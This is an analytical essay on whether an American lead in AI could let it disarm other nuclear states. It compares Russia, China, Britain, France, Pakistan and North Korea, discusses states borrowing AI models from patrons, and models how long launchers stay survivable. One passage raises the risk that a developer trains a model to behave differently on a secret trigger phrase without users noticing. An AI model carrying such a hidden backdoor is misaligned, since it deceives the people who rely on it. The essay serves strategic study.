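*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks nuclear states by how well they could resist an American lead in AI. It puts China first, Russia second and all the smaller powers last. China ranks highest because it has its own AI industry. The essay argues that even if the United States got ahead, China could automate its factories and develop new weapons quickly enough to keep Washington uncertain. That uncertainty would give China time to improve its forces, which would give it still more time. This argument has some support from CAISI, which sees a growing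 number of Chinese companies developing leading models, so sabotaging one company would not leave China without AI.

This reasoning applies to a contest that lasts for years. In a surprise attack next year, Russia would probably be harder to disarm than China, because it has about seven times as many warheads, more than twice as many missile submarines and nearly twice as much territory. The essay acknowledges that China has fewer warheads and a less developed triad.

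The essay's case against Russia is mostly that its economy would become irrelevant and its government might collapse, as the Soviet one did. This concerns political survival, but a poor Russia could keep its submarines hidden for a long time before its government fell. Russia would become easier to disarm if it could no longer afford to maintain the submarines or update their defences.

The essay treats small powers as easier targets because they have fewer warheads, less varied forces and more dependence on others. However, their forces are vulnerable in importantly different ways. Britain's single submarine at sea is safer today than most of Pakistan's or North Korea's launchers, but one breakthrough in tracking submarines could expose it. North Korea has several ways to hide its missile trucks on land. An attacker that had lost track of all of them would need about 4,200 warheads of 100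 kilotons to cover the country, more than the entire American stockpile. It would need far fewer if it knew which roads and tunnels the trucks used.

Pakistan's missiles cannot reach the United States, so to deter Washington it has to threaten American bases or partners within range. A better AI model would not change that unless Pakistan also had a longer-range missile. The United States could also give India the locations of Pakistani launchers, which would let India benefit from the American lead in AI without having one itself.

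Depending on an ally can help a state as well as weaken it. Britain shares a pool of missiles with the United States, so it would be in serious trouble if the two became enemies. Against China, the alliance helps Britain. Pimpale notes that an attacker might have to neutralise several NATO arsenals at once, although he is unsure whether the allies would fight for each other.

A more plausible order for the next few years, from hardest to easiest to disarm with a strike, is therefore Russia, then China, then Britain and France, then Pakistan and North Korea. Britain and France would become the easiest if submarines became easy to track, and China might become harder to disarm than Russia if AI progress kept transforming weapons for a decade.

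### Borrowing someone else's AI

A state without an AI industry could ask a patron for help. China could rent its models to Russia and supply satellite warnings of an American attack. But if Russian officers used a model in a Chinese data centre to plan the routes of their missile trucks, China might learn where the trucks were going. It could also withdraw the service during a crisis.

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. UK AISI points out that users can run them privately and that the developer cannot change or withdraw a copy. They are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated hacking attempt cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with the Anthropic models it tested. A poor state would still need chips and engineers, but it would spend much less than it would to train its own model.

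Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s Russia will rely on open models several years behind the frontier. Open models are only months behind now, so he may be too pessimistic. However, many of the best ones come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. Russia would keep the copies it had, but they would fall another year behind every year.

Trust would remain a problem even on private computers, because a developer might have trained a model to behave differently when given a particular phrase, and the user might never find out. CAISI, a US government body, found security shortcomings in earlier DeepSeek models. The US is China's main rival, but a Russian general would have good reason to worry about the same thing.

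Using a public AI model to choose hiding places would also be risky for North Korea, because the United States could run the same model and see which places it tends to recommend. Fearon proposes choosing sites at random instead. Ten coin flips in a closed room can select one of 1,024 sites, and no AI can predict the result without information from inside the room. The attacker would have to watch the truck move or intercept its orders.

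A regime can use a borrowed AI model most safely where people can check the result. It could have the model examine satellite photographs of its own bases to see what an enemy might notice, or look for flaws in its communications software. Letting the model decide whether to launch would be far more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states should have less reason to take risks with AI when they are confident in their second strike. If so, the states most tempted to take such risks would be those that feared for their arsenals, possibly because they were behind in AI.

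### The strongest version of each claim

In the most extreme version of the parity claim, the first state with superintelligence gains a weapon that overwhelms every enemy system. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers this possible and quotes a comparison with the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out nuclear deterrence, since the Aztecs could not retaliate by destroying Spanish cities. Fearon also objects that people cannot have a useful discussion about policy if they may imagine any capability consistent with the laws of physics.

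*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, more defensibly, that a deterrent gives a state time, but that the state needs access to good AI to use that time to keep its deterrent working. In the essay's hypothetical, the United States acquires a fully developed ICBM in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers, and is strongly tempted to strike. In reality, missiles improved slowly enough for the Soviet Union to build silos and submarines.

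On this view, a state must be able to improve its defences about as fast as its rival improves its methods of attack, but it doesn't need to match the rival's AI models. Suppose each launcher has a 5 percent chance of escaping an attack, and better AI halves that chance every year. Suppose also that the rival will strike once it is 99 percent sure of destroying every launcher. The table shows how long the deterrent lasts if each launcher's chance of escaping is independent of the others'.

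| Launchers | No countermeasures | Countermeasures double the chance of escape every two years | Countermeasures double it every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | Indefinitely |
| 10 | 5.6 years | 11.3 years | Indefinitely |
| 100 | 9 years | 18 years | Indefinitely |

Building ten times as many launchers adds only a few years if the attacker keeps improving. Under these assumptions, the essay is right that an arsenal without new countermeasures only delays the danger.

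The strongest rival argument is that there must be a limit to how much the attacker can improve. Fearon says a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together, and that even a state without advanced AI has many ways to add more uncertainty. A richer attacker could buy more hardware, but each extra part could also fail.

If these problems always left each launcher at least a 1 percent chance of escaping, there would be at least about a 10 percent chance that one of ten launchers survived, however far the attacker's AI advanced. The attacker could never be 99 percent sure of destroying all ten, though it could just reach that level against a single submarine. Fearon's argument applies to forces that a state has properly dispersed and protected, so it is much less reassuring for a regime that keeps its warheads in a few known depots.
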